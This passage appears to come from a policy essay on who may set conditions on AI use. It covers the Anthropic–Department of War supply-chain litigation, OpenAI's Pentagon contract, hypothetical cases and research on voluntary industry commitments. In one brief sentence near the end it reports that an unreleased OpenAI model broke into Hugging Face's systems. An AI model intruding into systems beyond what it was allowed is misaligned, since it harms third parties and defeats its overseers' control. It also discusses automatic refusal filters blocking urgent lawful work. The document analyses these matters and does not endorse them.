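But the majority's concern about future models does not depend on either incident. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government gave up its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, and that the judges found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The department's own tests, the obvious safeguard, would probably catch a model that refused to analyse satellite photographs, but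 might miss one that refused only in a rare situation no tester thought of.

The judges also applied different standards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was involved. The law firm adds that the majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or her finding that Anthropic had none. The two rulings can therefore both be right on the statutes.

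The two rulings conflict on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority in Washington found that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term. They differ partly because Lin was also reviewing the two social media posts and the ban on all commercial dealings, which went far beyond procurement. The Washington court was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, a step that a buyer could more plausibly have taken over a contract term alone.

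The majority accepted that due process allowed the department to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. Anthropic did get a hearing of sorts, as the department reconsidered its decision and reaffirmed it on June 3 (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). But the claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with the department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months and its continued negotiations with Anthropic the day after Hegseth signed.

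### The dissent and the request for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Steptoe reports that she read the statute as requiring malicious intent, as section 3252 does. At the oral argument in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

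The statute's wording partly supports each side. Judges often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it, and "otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious tampering, so it may cover only similar acts. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and not to "extract data", the item just before "otherwise manipulate". The phrase "any person" also makes it hard to limit the statute to foreign enemies. Henderson's point about openness does not depend on these details. A hidden flaw is dangerous because the buyer cannot plan for it, whereas the department knew about both bans and could have bought another product for the tasks they covered.

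In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's statements when it passed the law describe different threats. Courts disagree about how much such statements should count, and Frazier concedes that they do not settle a case.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

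By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly in a dispute about military supply.

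### What the exclusion still forbids

The FASCSA exclusion remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding and to check their work for both direct and indirect uses of Claude. A contractor may have to certify that it does not use Claude.

This is still much less than Hegseth announced in February, when he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In the California case, the government's lawyers retreated from that position, saying that the section 3252 designation would not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for the department's security systems. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*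 lists these assurances. A contractor that dropped Claude entirely on February 28 did more than the government later said the law required.

The limits of the FASCSA exclusion are also unclear. Steptoe reported in October that the department had not yet posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has suggested that contractors may not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, a restriction that may go further than the statute allows.

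Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with the company. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, and White House officials discussed working together on it. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, began deploying Mythos around that time.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes", as the department wanted, but the department can use OpenAI's models only in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety systems.

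Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, has argued that this arrangement may constrain the department more than a written ban would. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had two explicit bans but could neither see nor block a breach, whereas OpenAI may be able to do both. Cloud-only access also makes some uses impractical, whatever the contract allows. For example, a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection cannot depend on a model in a data centre.

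The arrangement may not hold under pressure. A safety system examines requests, and identical requests can serve very different purposes. An analyst who asks a model to match two lists of names might be tracing a foreign spy ring or compiling files on American protesters. The protection also depends on how much classified traffic OpenAI's staff and software are allowed to see.

The contract may also undermine the safeguards. A written ban would give OpenAI a legal reason to refuse a use, but this contract allows "all lawful purposes." If OpenAI's system blocks something lawful, the department therefore has a legal basis to say that it is not getting what it paid for. OpenAI could then loosen the safeguards, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

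Amodei told his staff in a memo, which the press later published, that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken over his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence by itself. The September ruling raises a more serious problem for OpenAI. If training a model to decline tasks counts as manipulating it, then a system that blocks the military's requests as they are made seems to fall under the statute at least as clearly. The department accepted OpenAI's safety systems when it signed, which would make an exclusion harder to justify as necessary but would not stop the department from changing its mind.

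### Terms for civilian agencies, and limits from Congress

The same argument spread to civilian purchasing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, made a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government. It suspended the deal on the day of Trump's post. In March 2026 the GSA drafted a contract clause for AI purchases that would have overridden vendors' usage policies. In June it revised the draft, removing a sweeping licence for the government.

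A standard clause of this kind matters more to most companies than Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic. Anthropic could argue with an under secretary for three months, but a small firm selling a document-search tool to a housing agency would receive the clause with the rest of the paperwork, much as Larkspur receives Anthropic's terms. If the firm had built the tool on another company's model, it would have to provide it to the agency free of the developer's usage policy while still being bound by that policy itself.

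Some members of Congress proposed putting limits on military AI into the 2027 defence bill, the annual act that authorises the military's programmes. An "any lawful use" clause permits only what the law permits, so if Congress banned a model from launching a strike without a human decision, the ban would apply under every contract containing the clause, including OpenAI's. The department could not avoid the ban by changing supplier, as it could with a vendor's policy.

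A statute alone would not solve the problem of detecting breaches, since the systems would still be classified. But inspectors and congressional committees can demand records that a vendor cannot, and staff are better protected when they report a breach of law than a breach of a software contract.

### Who had leverage

Anthropic could refuse a deal, as any seller can. This gave it some leverage because the department liked the product, needed up to six months to replace it, and was still offering new drafts after the deadline had passed. But the refusal covered only Claude, so any developer willing to accept "all lawful uses" could supply a model for the uses Anthropic had ruled out.

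The department was free to stop buying from Anthropic, as Amodei accepted from the beginning and Lin confirmed. If it had done only that, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. That loss would have been painful but survivable for a company that sells mainly to businesses, and Anthropic had evidently decided it could bear it.

Anthropic estimated that the measures of late February would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone, at least ten times the maximum value of the agreement. No private customer could have done this, because a customer that dislikes Anthropic's terms can cancel its own account but cannot tell the Treasury and the defence industry to cancel theirs.

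The comparison of costs in the previous section assumes that the deployer faces the sanction, but here the developer was sanctioned for insisting on a condition. With several billion dollars at stake, most companies would give up a restriction they could not enforce. Anthropic could hold out partly because it had other customers and because Lin issued an injunction within a month. A start-up that sold only to the military would have had no revenue while it waited for a ruling.

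The department feared unenforceable terms even though it could have signed them and quietly broken them. One explanation is that large public bodies often follow the contracts they sign, because their lawyers and contracting officers insist on it. Another, which the Washington court accepted, is that a developer that cares enough to write a ban may later train it into the model.

A ban in the contract alone does not let developers detect or stop a breach on an isolated military system. Building the ban into the model could stop a breach, but while that ruling stands, doing so also gives the government a ground for excluding the supplier.

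## Who has the right to set conditions

Neither court in the Anthropic dispute had to decide whether a company ought to limit what a public body may lawfully do. A company's leverage does not settle that question, and Anthropic may have been right to insist on its two bans even though it could not enforce them.

### The argument from accountable government

People who think developers have no business restricting public bodies usually reason like this:

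1. Officials who answer to voters, legislatures and courts should decide which lawful things a public body does.
2. A vendor that forbids one of those things takes part of the decision away from them.
3. Nobody should hold part of such a decision without answering for it in the same way.
4. The restriction is therefore illegitimate, even if the public body signed a contract containing it.

The America First Policy Institute made a similar argument in its brief for the government in Washington. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, its chief legal affairs officer, O'Neill (2026), writes that control of military operations cannot rest with "a private permission structure". She argues that a company that markets itself as indispensable to the country's future cannot then decide when the country may use its technology for defence.

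Anthropic accepts that officials should decide. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But voters and courts can hold officials accountable only for actions they can find out about, and much military work is secret. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'*, add that a government can signal that it does not intend to follow its own laws. These are good reasons to check officials more closely, but weaker reasons to give that job to a company, which voters cannot remove.

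Officials can also have the authority to decide what the government does without having the authority to make others help. A city council can vote to build a stadium, but no builder has to bid for the work unless a statute requires it.

#### Does a restriction take the decision away?

Who has the right to set conditions depends on what else the public body can buy. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another contractor. An army that cannot use Claude to launch strikes can still decide to launch them, because it can use another model, train its own or keep a person in charge of the launch. Hegseth's remark that he had other vendors is hard to reconcile with his charge three days later that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over operations.

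In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), the law professor Michael Dorf treats Anthropic as something like a conscientious objector, comparing it with religious employers who sought exemptions from providing insurance for contraception that they regarded as tantamount to abortion. Dorf calls Anthropic's position principled, even noble, but does not think that refusing to sell is itself speech. The religious employers relied chiefly on a statute about religious freedom, and a company with secular scruples has no obvious equivalent. A federal court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, although the majority had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

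A condition goes further than a refusal because it governs what buyers do with a product they already have. A truck maker that sells to the army does not choose the army's routes. Software vendors, however, commonly license their products on terms that restrict use, and agencies often accept those terms. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four associations note that Congress has for over thirty years told agencies to buy commercial products where practicable. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agrees that customary commercial terms are the default, but notes that the government can insist on broader rights for software. A public body that accepts a restriction could therefore usually, at least in principle, have asked for different terms.

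#### Limits on what the model can do

Some restrictions are closer to a warning than to a veto. Tillipman separates refusals based on the vendor's distrust of the model's answer from those that protect the vendor's reputation. A vendor may block legal or medical questions because the answers could be confidently wrong. The General Services Administration's March draft would have banned both kinds of refusal while demanding truthful outputs. It left open who would bear the loss if a vendor relaxed a safeguard and an agency relied on a wrong answer.

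Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was of this kind. Amodei defended the surveillance ban partly for the same reason, telling the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

If a model is unreliable, its developer has good reason to warn the customer, and to decline a use that it expects to kill people by mistake. But the people responsible for the operation should decide how much error is acceptable. An army might want a model that misidentifies one target in fifty if its own exhausted soldiers do worse.

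### The case for developers

Developers know a good deal about how their models fail. Amodei told the department in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' behaviour and not from second-guessing military expertise. The department tests each new version itself, so developers have an advantage but are not the only ones with this knowledge.

Another argument is that the law lags behind. In a joint brief, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued that gaps in the law make a company's resistance important for privacy. The clearest American example involves data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Samir Jain of CDT says government agencies already exploit the "data broker loophole", and that AI would enormously expand what the Pentagon could do with the data.

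The loophole seems to have mattered in the negotiations. In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026) writes that, according to the leaked Anthropic memo, talks failed because the company refused to delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covered information from brokers. Irpan also warns that reports conflict on why the talks failed.

Allison-Hope and Levine, who both work on business and human rights, apply the argument beyond the United States. A company that accepts the US government's demand for "all lawful use" will find it harder to refuse the same demand from a government with worse laws. They want developers to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies facing conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour internationally recognised rights. Developers would then have a standard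 they did not write, though they would still decide what it meant in each case.

However, a gap in the law is sometimes deliberate. If legislators have debated a ban and voted it down, a developer that imposes the ban on a public body anyway is overruling them. The argument is strongest for a capability so new that no legislature has considered it.

Finally, developers may be the only outsiders with a say before a secret system goes into use, since courts review it later, if at all. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. They wrote that no company could keep a commitment to safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

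### Who checks the developer

Nobody outside Anthropic voted on its military policy, which allowed offensive cyber operations and banned mass surveillance of Americans but not of people in other countries. Those people might have set different limits.

The public has some influence over AI companies. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within days, after a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the new terms by posting an internal memo on X. This is a crude form of accountability, because the boycotters were self-selected and had not seen the whole contract.

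A firm can also change its mind. Altman told employees that at least one rival would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want", and that he expected it to be xAI. Such competition pushes every developer towards fewer limits. A safeguard that depends on one company's resolve may end when the company changes its chief executive or has a bad quarter.

Dependence weakens the developers' case more than either of these, because a buyer's freedom to go elsewhere is of little use if switching takes longer than the buyer can wait. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until it had a replacement. TechNet describes similar dependence among contractors, whose engineers cannot cleanly remove code that Claude wrote and often cannot tell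 which code that is. The associations meant this to show how much harm the exclusion does, but it also supports O'Neill's argument that once a company is "materially intertwined" with national security, the government may treat its conditions as a risk.

Tillipman thinks that governments should insist on exit rights before they sign a contract, so that an agency can recreate its data and workflows with another provider. A developer that makes leaving easy, as Amodei offered to do for the department, has a much better claim to set limits than one that makes it hard.

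### Contracts in place of laws

Tillipman favours neither side and calls contracts "structurally insufficient" for governing domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. A contract binds only those who signed it, and the parties negotiate it without public debate. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that objects to the government's actions must typically keep working and seek money later. Military AI deals may instead be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules and offer only the protections the parties wrote in. A supplier with the right to terminate can withdraw its product, but by then the forbidden use has happened.

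A condition can also fail because of its wording. OpenAI's amendment provides that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". Suppose an analyst asks the system for everybody who contacted a foreign suspect, and the answer names 4,000 Americans. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may leave incidental results like these outside the ban. The department would be the first to interpret the word, and probably the only one during the operation.

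She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. That seems like the right aim, but it leaves open what a developer should do while Congress does nothing. Even a contract term that nobody can enforce may make a contracting officer hesitate or give a whistleblower something to cite. A better safeguard would be preferable, but the weakness of the existing one isn't obviously a reason to drop it.

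### Briefs from outside

By April 22, Anthropic's lawyers could list dozens of supporters who had filed briefs in Washington, including OpenAI and Google employees, retired military officers and Catholic theologians. No outside party had yet filed one for the government. The America First Policy Institute did so the next day.

The number of supporters is weak evidence about who should set conditions on the military, because several of them were arguing about something else. TechNet mainly argued that a disagreement over commercial terms is not a security risk. A group of 149 former judges argued that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review, according to their lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2026). A reader could agree with both and still think that vendors should not restrict lawful military work. The theologians addressed the question more directly in October, when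 they urged a rehearing on the ground that Anthropic's position conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the institute opposed a rehearing and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world. Those warnings support the government's position to some extent, since a private company is an odd place to keep the controls on something so dangerous. But they are equally a reason to limit what the military does with it.

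### What a regulator owes a deployer

A regulator does not need a deployer's agreement, so the fairness of its conditions must come from how it sets and applies them. It first needs legal authority, which Hegseth lacked when he ordered military contractors to drop Anthropic entirely.

Notice should include the facts behind a demand as well as the demand itself. Anthropic knew that the department disliked its terms, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company learned the factual basis for the designation only through its lawsuit.

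Reasons have to be specific enough to dispute. Section 3252, like section 4713, requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth's documents repeated the statutory phrase without discussing any such measure, and his six identical letters to congressional committees didn't discuss one either. Judge Lin inferred that he had never made a reasoned determination. The former officials similarly complained that the public announcement came first, "with rationales supplied after the fact".

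American courts decide when a hearing must take place by applying the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh what the affected party stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much extra steps would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those steps. The government may, for example, freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning, because a warning would let the group move it.

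The test works well for AI deployers. If Larkspur's chatbot were telling suicidal teenagers how to kill themselves, a court could justifiably stop it immediately and hear the company a week later. If Larkspur had merely failed to publish its account of how its age check works, giving it a few weeks' notice would harm almost nobody, and the company might show that it had published the account and the page had moved.

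Proportion means choosing the mildest measure that deals with the danger. Lin pointed out that the department could have removed Claude under its ordinary purchasing powers, with Anthropic's willing help. The government replied that those powers would not adequately cover cases where Anthropic was another company's subcontractor. That is a reasonable worry, but Michael had not raised it in his memorandum, and existing rules on subcontractors appear to address it. California's response to Waymo was more proportionate because it restricted only freeway driving.

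All this takes time, and people remain exposed to the danger in the meantime. A regulator can reduce that exposure by setting short deadlines and taking replies in writing, or by acting first and hearing the deployer soon afterwards.

Developers seldom give their customers such procedures. Where there are many suppliers, the customer's freedom to leave is a fair substitute.

### A sole supplier to hospitals

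Suppose that a company called Tarn supplies the only AI system that works with the records of a region's 60 public hospitals, and that switching to another system would take the hospitals two years. Tarn's terms forbid two lawful uses. Hospitals may not use the system to set children's drug doses, because Tarn tested it only on adults. They also may not use it to prepare cases of assisted dying, which the region's legislature has legalised but Tarn's founders think is wrong.

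The ban on children's doses is easy to defend. Tarn knows what it tested, and a hospital that disagreed would have to run trials of its own. Tarn should still publish its evidence, and lift the ban if a hospital produces better evidence.

The ban on assisted dying has nothing to do with reliability, and the founders cannot complain that the law has lagged behind, because the legislature has decided the question. If the hospitals could buy elsewhere, the founders would resemble Dorf's religious employers and could reasonably refuse to take part in something they oppose. But the hospitals cannot switch for two years, and during that time the founders' objection affects patients who never chose the supplier.

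The ban's effect depends on what doctors can do without the software. If they can prepare a case by hand in an extra hour, the founders' moral objection should probably prevail. If the hospitals have dismantled the manual process, the ban comes close to nullifying the statute, and the seller's right to decline no longer seems enough to justify it. The hospitals share the blame if the ban was in the contract when they signed, but they have a stronger complaint if Tarn added it later on 30 days' notice.

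A regulator with the legal power could then require Tarn to allow the use while the hospitals moved to another supplier. The regulator would owe Tarn the same notice, reasons and hearing that it owes a deployer.

### An emergency at night

Suppose attackers have broken into a city's waterworks. At two in the morning, engineers find a malicious program changing the chemical doses. They ask a hosted model to work out how it spreads and to write a tool that disables it. The developer's safeguards block the request because it looks like an attack, an older model gives a useless answer, and nobody at the developer is awake to make an exception.

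The accountable-government argument is most persuasive here. The work is lawful and urgent, the engineers answer to the city, and an automatic filter has blocked them based on choices the developer made months earlier for millions of other users. But attackers would also claim to be in an emergency, so a filter that anyone could override would not stop them.

The developer can meet both concerns by vetting the waterworks in advance and giving it an override that records each use for later review. The engineers could act at once and explain themselves the next day, much as a government in an emergency may act first and hold a hearing afterwards. The waterworks would have to apply before it needed the override, and stolen credentials would remain a danger.

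A phone line for exceptions, like the one Michael says Anthropic proposed to the department, would work less well because it would slow the engineers down and give the developer's staff a decision that belongs to the city.

With weapons, there may be no time for a call. Irpan mentions reports that the Anthropic dispute began with a hypothetical question about automated missile defence, where the defenders might have only minutes. A later review could not undo a wrong launch either. The exception would have to be in the rule from the start, perhaps by letting a system fire at incoming missiles without a human decision but never at people. In Tillipman's view, Congress should write that rule.

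## Imposed, negotiated and voluntary conditions compared

A regulator or developer with the right to set a safety condition can impose it, negotiate it with each deployer, or ask deployers to adopt it voluntarily. A voluntary promise is quick to get, but the deployer can easily drop it. A law takes longer but also binds deployers that would never have promised anything.

### Five points of comparison

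| | Imposed | Negotiated | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone the law or the developer's terms cover, including those who object | Only those who reach a deal | Only those who come forward |
| Precision | Can be exact, but one wording has to fit many products | Can fit one deployer's product | The promiser picks the words |
| Durability | Until the authority changes it | Until the contract ends or both sides agree to change it | Until the promiser changes its mind |
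| Ease of checking | Good if the rule requires records and someone inspects them | Depends on the rights to information in the contract | Usually limited to what the promiser publishes |
| Cost | Making and enforcing the rule, plus the harm to deployers it fits badly | Time and lawyers for every deal | Very little to make, more to keep |

A condition's reach matters most when the deployers most likely to cause harm are also the least likely to cooperate. If a government asked lenders to promise that a person would review every loan application their software rejects, the lenders that already do this would probably sign first, while Halden, the fictional Dutch lender that dropped its reviews, might not reply.

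Imposed conditions are less durable than they look. Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect, the EU postponed its main duties for deployers by at least 16 months, and Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice. A negotiated clause can be more durable because neither side can change it alone during the contract.

Negotiating with many deployers takes a lot of staff time. If a regulator negotiated separate terms with 3,000 lenders and each deal took 40 staff hours, the total would be 120,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for a year. The regulator could bargain with a trade association instead, but most lenders would then have as little say as they would over a statute.

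### What companies promised the White House

Most research on AI commitments concerns developers. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well each company had kept them.

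Researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has an outside group attack its models to find weaknesses. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 83.3%, and Apple worst, with 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The average for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference is about what Palantir's full marks in the detailed table would add to the average.

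A score of 53% does not mean companies kept 53% of their promises. Some scores may be too low, because a company that guards its weights well may have good reason not to disclose how. Other scores are too generous. The commitment to mark AI-generated images and sound scored 92%, partly because companies that generate neither passed automatically. All 16 companies also got credit for describing what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them.

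The commitments were hard to score fairly because they were vague and came with no means of checking compliance. One commits companies to "protecting children" without specifying how. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some months after making a promise, listing what they did and what they would have done without the promise.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

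The frameworks were due by February 10, 2025. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the original 16 signatories. None got better than a B-, and six got an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still not published a framework.

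Publishing a safety framework did not ensure that it was strong either. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. This is a hard test for a young industry, but a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

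The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem than the scores. Under many of them, a company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development. A company that has promised to consider pausing can continue development and still keep its promise, and an outsider has no way to show otherwise.

### Rewriting the promise

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones. This protects OpenAI from losing customers to a careless competitor. But if every company reserved the same right, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

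By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again. It had concluded that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking ability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dated from 2023.

This time the changes made OpenAI's practices stricter. It added monitoring and introduced safeguards earlier in a model's development. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold. A pause sets a company back against its rivals, so it is better evidence of serious commitment than a policy document.

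Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This may have been a sensible compromise, but OpenAI had set the threshold, judged whether Astra had reached it and begun rewriting the rules as its models got there, without needing anyone else's agreement.

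Anthropic, by contrast, had insisted days before OpenAI announced its new measures that its safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Since each company writes its own rules, each may have been following its own.

### From developers to deployers

Large developers are in some ways an easy case for voluntary commitments. There are few of them, journalists follow them closely, and researchers grade their promises, which nobody does for a regional lender or a chain of clinics. Even so, large developers often leave no public evidence that they kept a promise to the White House, so one should probably expect less from deployers that nobody is watching.

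The inference is weak, though, because deployers can make much simpler promises. A parent can check in a minute whether Larkspur's chatbot offers a crisis line, whereas even a specialist would struggle to check whether a developer has done enough research on risks to society. Deployers also deal directly with the people who would notice a broken promise.

A few of the White House signatories mainly sell software products, including Adobe, which scored 37%, and Salesforce, which scored 50%. Wang and colleagues think that some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models, so these scores may show only that the companies signed commitments that did not suit them.

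None of these studies shows how the same companies would have behaved under a law. Wang and colleagues say there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory AI policies work better. Older industries have tried both for longer.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

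The codes specified what companies should organise but not what they should achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could satisfy by using less paper in its offices. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

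King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked by comparing members with non-members from 1990 to 1996. They added up each American plant's reported releases of about 250 chemicals, weighting the more toxic ones more heavily. They then compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business, and combined the results for each company.

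Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of the programme. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some of the estimates they improved more slowly.

King and Lenox are cautious about members' slower improvement, because it disappeared when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. The industry nearly halved its toxic releases over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members improve by drawing attention to them. They found no evidence that joining made a company cleaner, though this does not show that the programme had no effect.

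A company that wants to look safe has a strong reason to join a programme whose members are never checked. Joining also makes it harder for customers to tell careful members from careless ones. A badge for "responsible" companion chatbots could have the same effect if the companies behind it assessed themselves.

By 2002 the programme had become stricter, replacing its codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the reform. He thinks successful programmes usually have impartial checks and some threat behind them, from campaign groups or the government.

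### What a threat does to a promise

In 1998, the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli published a model of how a voluntary agreement depends on the law that might replace it. In the model, a regulator offers a company an agreement, and if they fail to agree, the legislature may pass a law.

Suppose a proposed law would make Halden have a person review every loan refusal, at a cost of €120,000 a year. Halden would start with the refusals that are easiest to check, so reviewing half of them would cost €30,000. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, its average cost to Halden is also €30,000, so Halden would agree to review up to half its refusals in exchange for dropping the proposal. The regulator can expect the law to produce a quarter of the reviews on average, so it would gain from any agreement for more than that.

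| Chance that the law passes | Least the regulator would accept | Most Halden would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% of refusals | 20% of refusals |
| 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 64% | 64% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Where the agreement falls within the range depends on who bargains better. In every row except the last, both sides can do better by agreeing than by waiting for the legislature, because Halden prefers a modest, certain cost to the chance of a large one. But if the threat of legislation is weak, the agreement may require very little. The regulator in this example cares only about the number of reviews, whereas Segerson and Miceli's regulator also considers the company's costs.

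*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) extends the analysis to several companies. Each would prefer that the others make the effort needed to avoid legislation, which can prevent any agreement. An agreement with a few big developers avoids much of this problem, but one with thousands of deployers would not.

There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* used membership of conservation groups to measure this threat, and found that companies released fewer toxic chemicals where it was greater. The paper also explains that companies may improve just enough that consumers no longer find it worth campaigning for a law, which might have demanded more. Everyone can still be better off, because companies and consumers spend less on lobbying and campaigning.

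A threat can get a company to promise more, but the company may not keep the promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

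The finding about explicit threats conflicts with Segerson and Miceli less than it seems to, because they model what a company agrees to do and assume that it will do it. A company that promises something to escape a penalty may lose interest once the penalty is gone. One that volunteers while inspections continue has some willingness and a reason to keep going. A regulator should therefore keep inspecting AI deployers after accepting their promises.

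### A code that companies may refuse to sign

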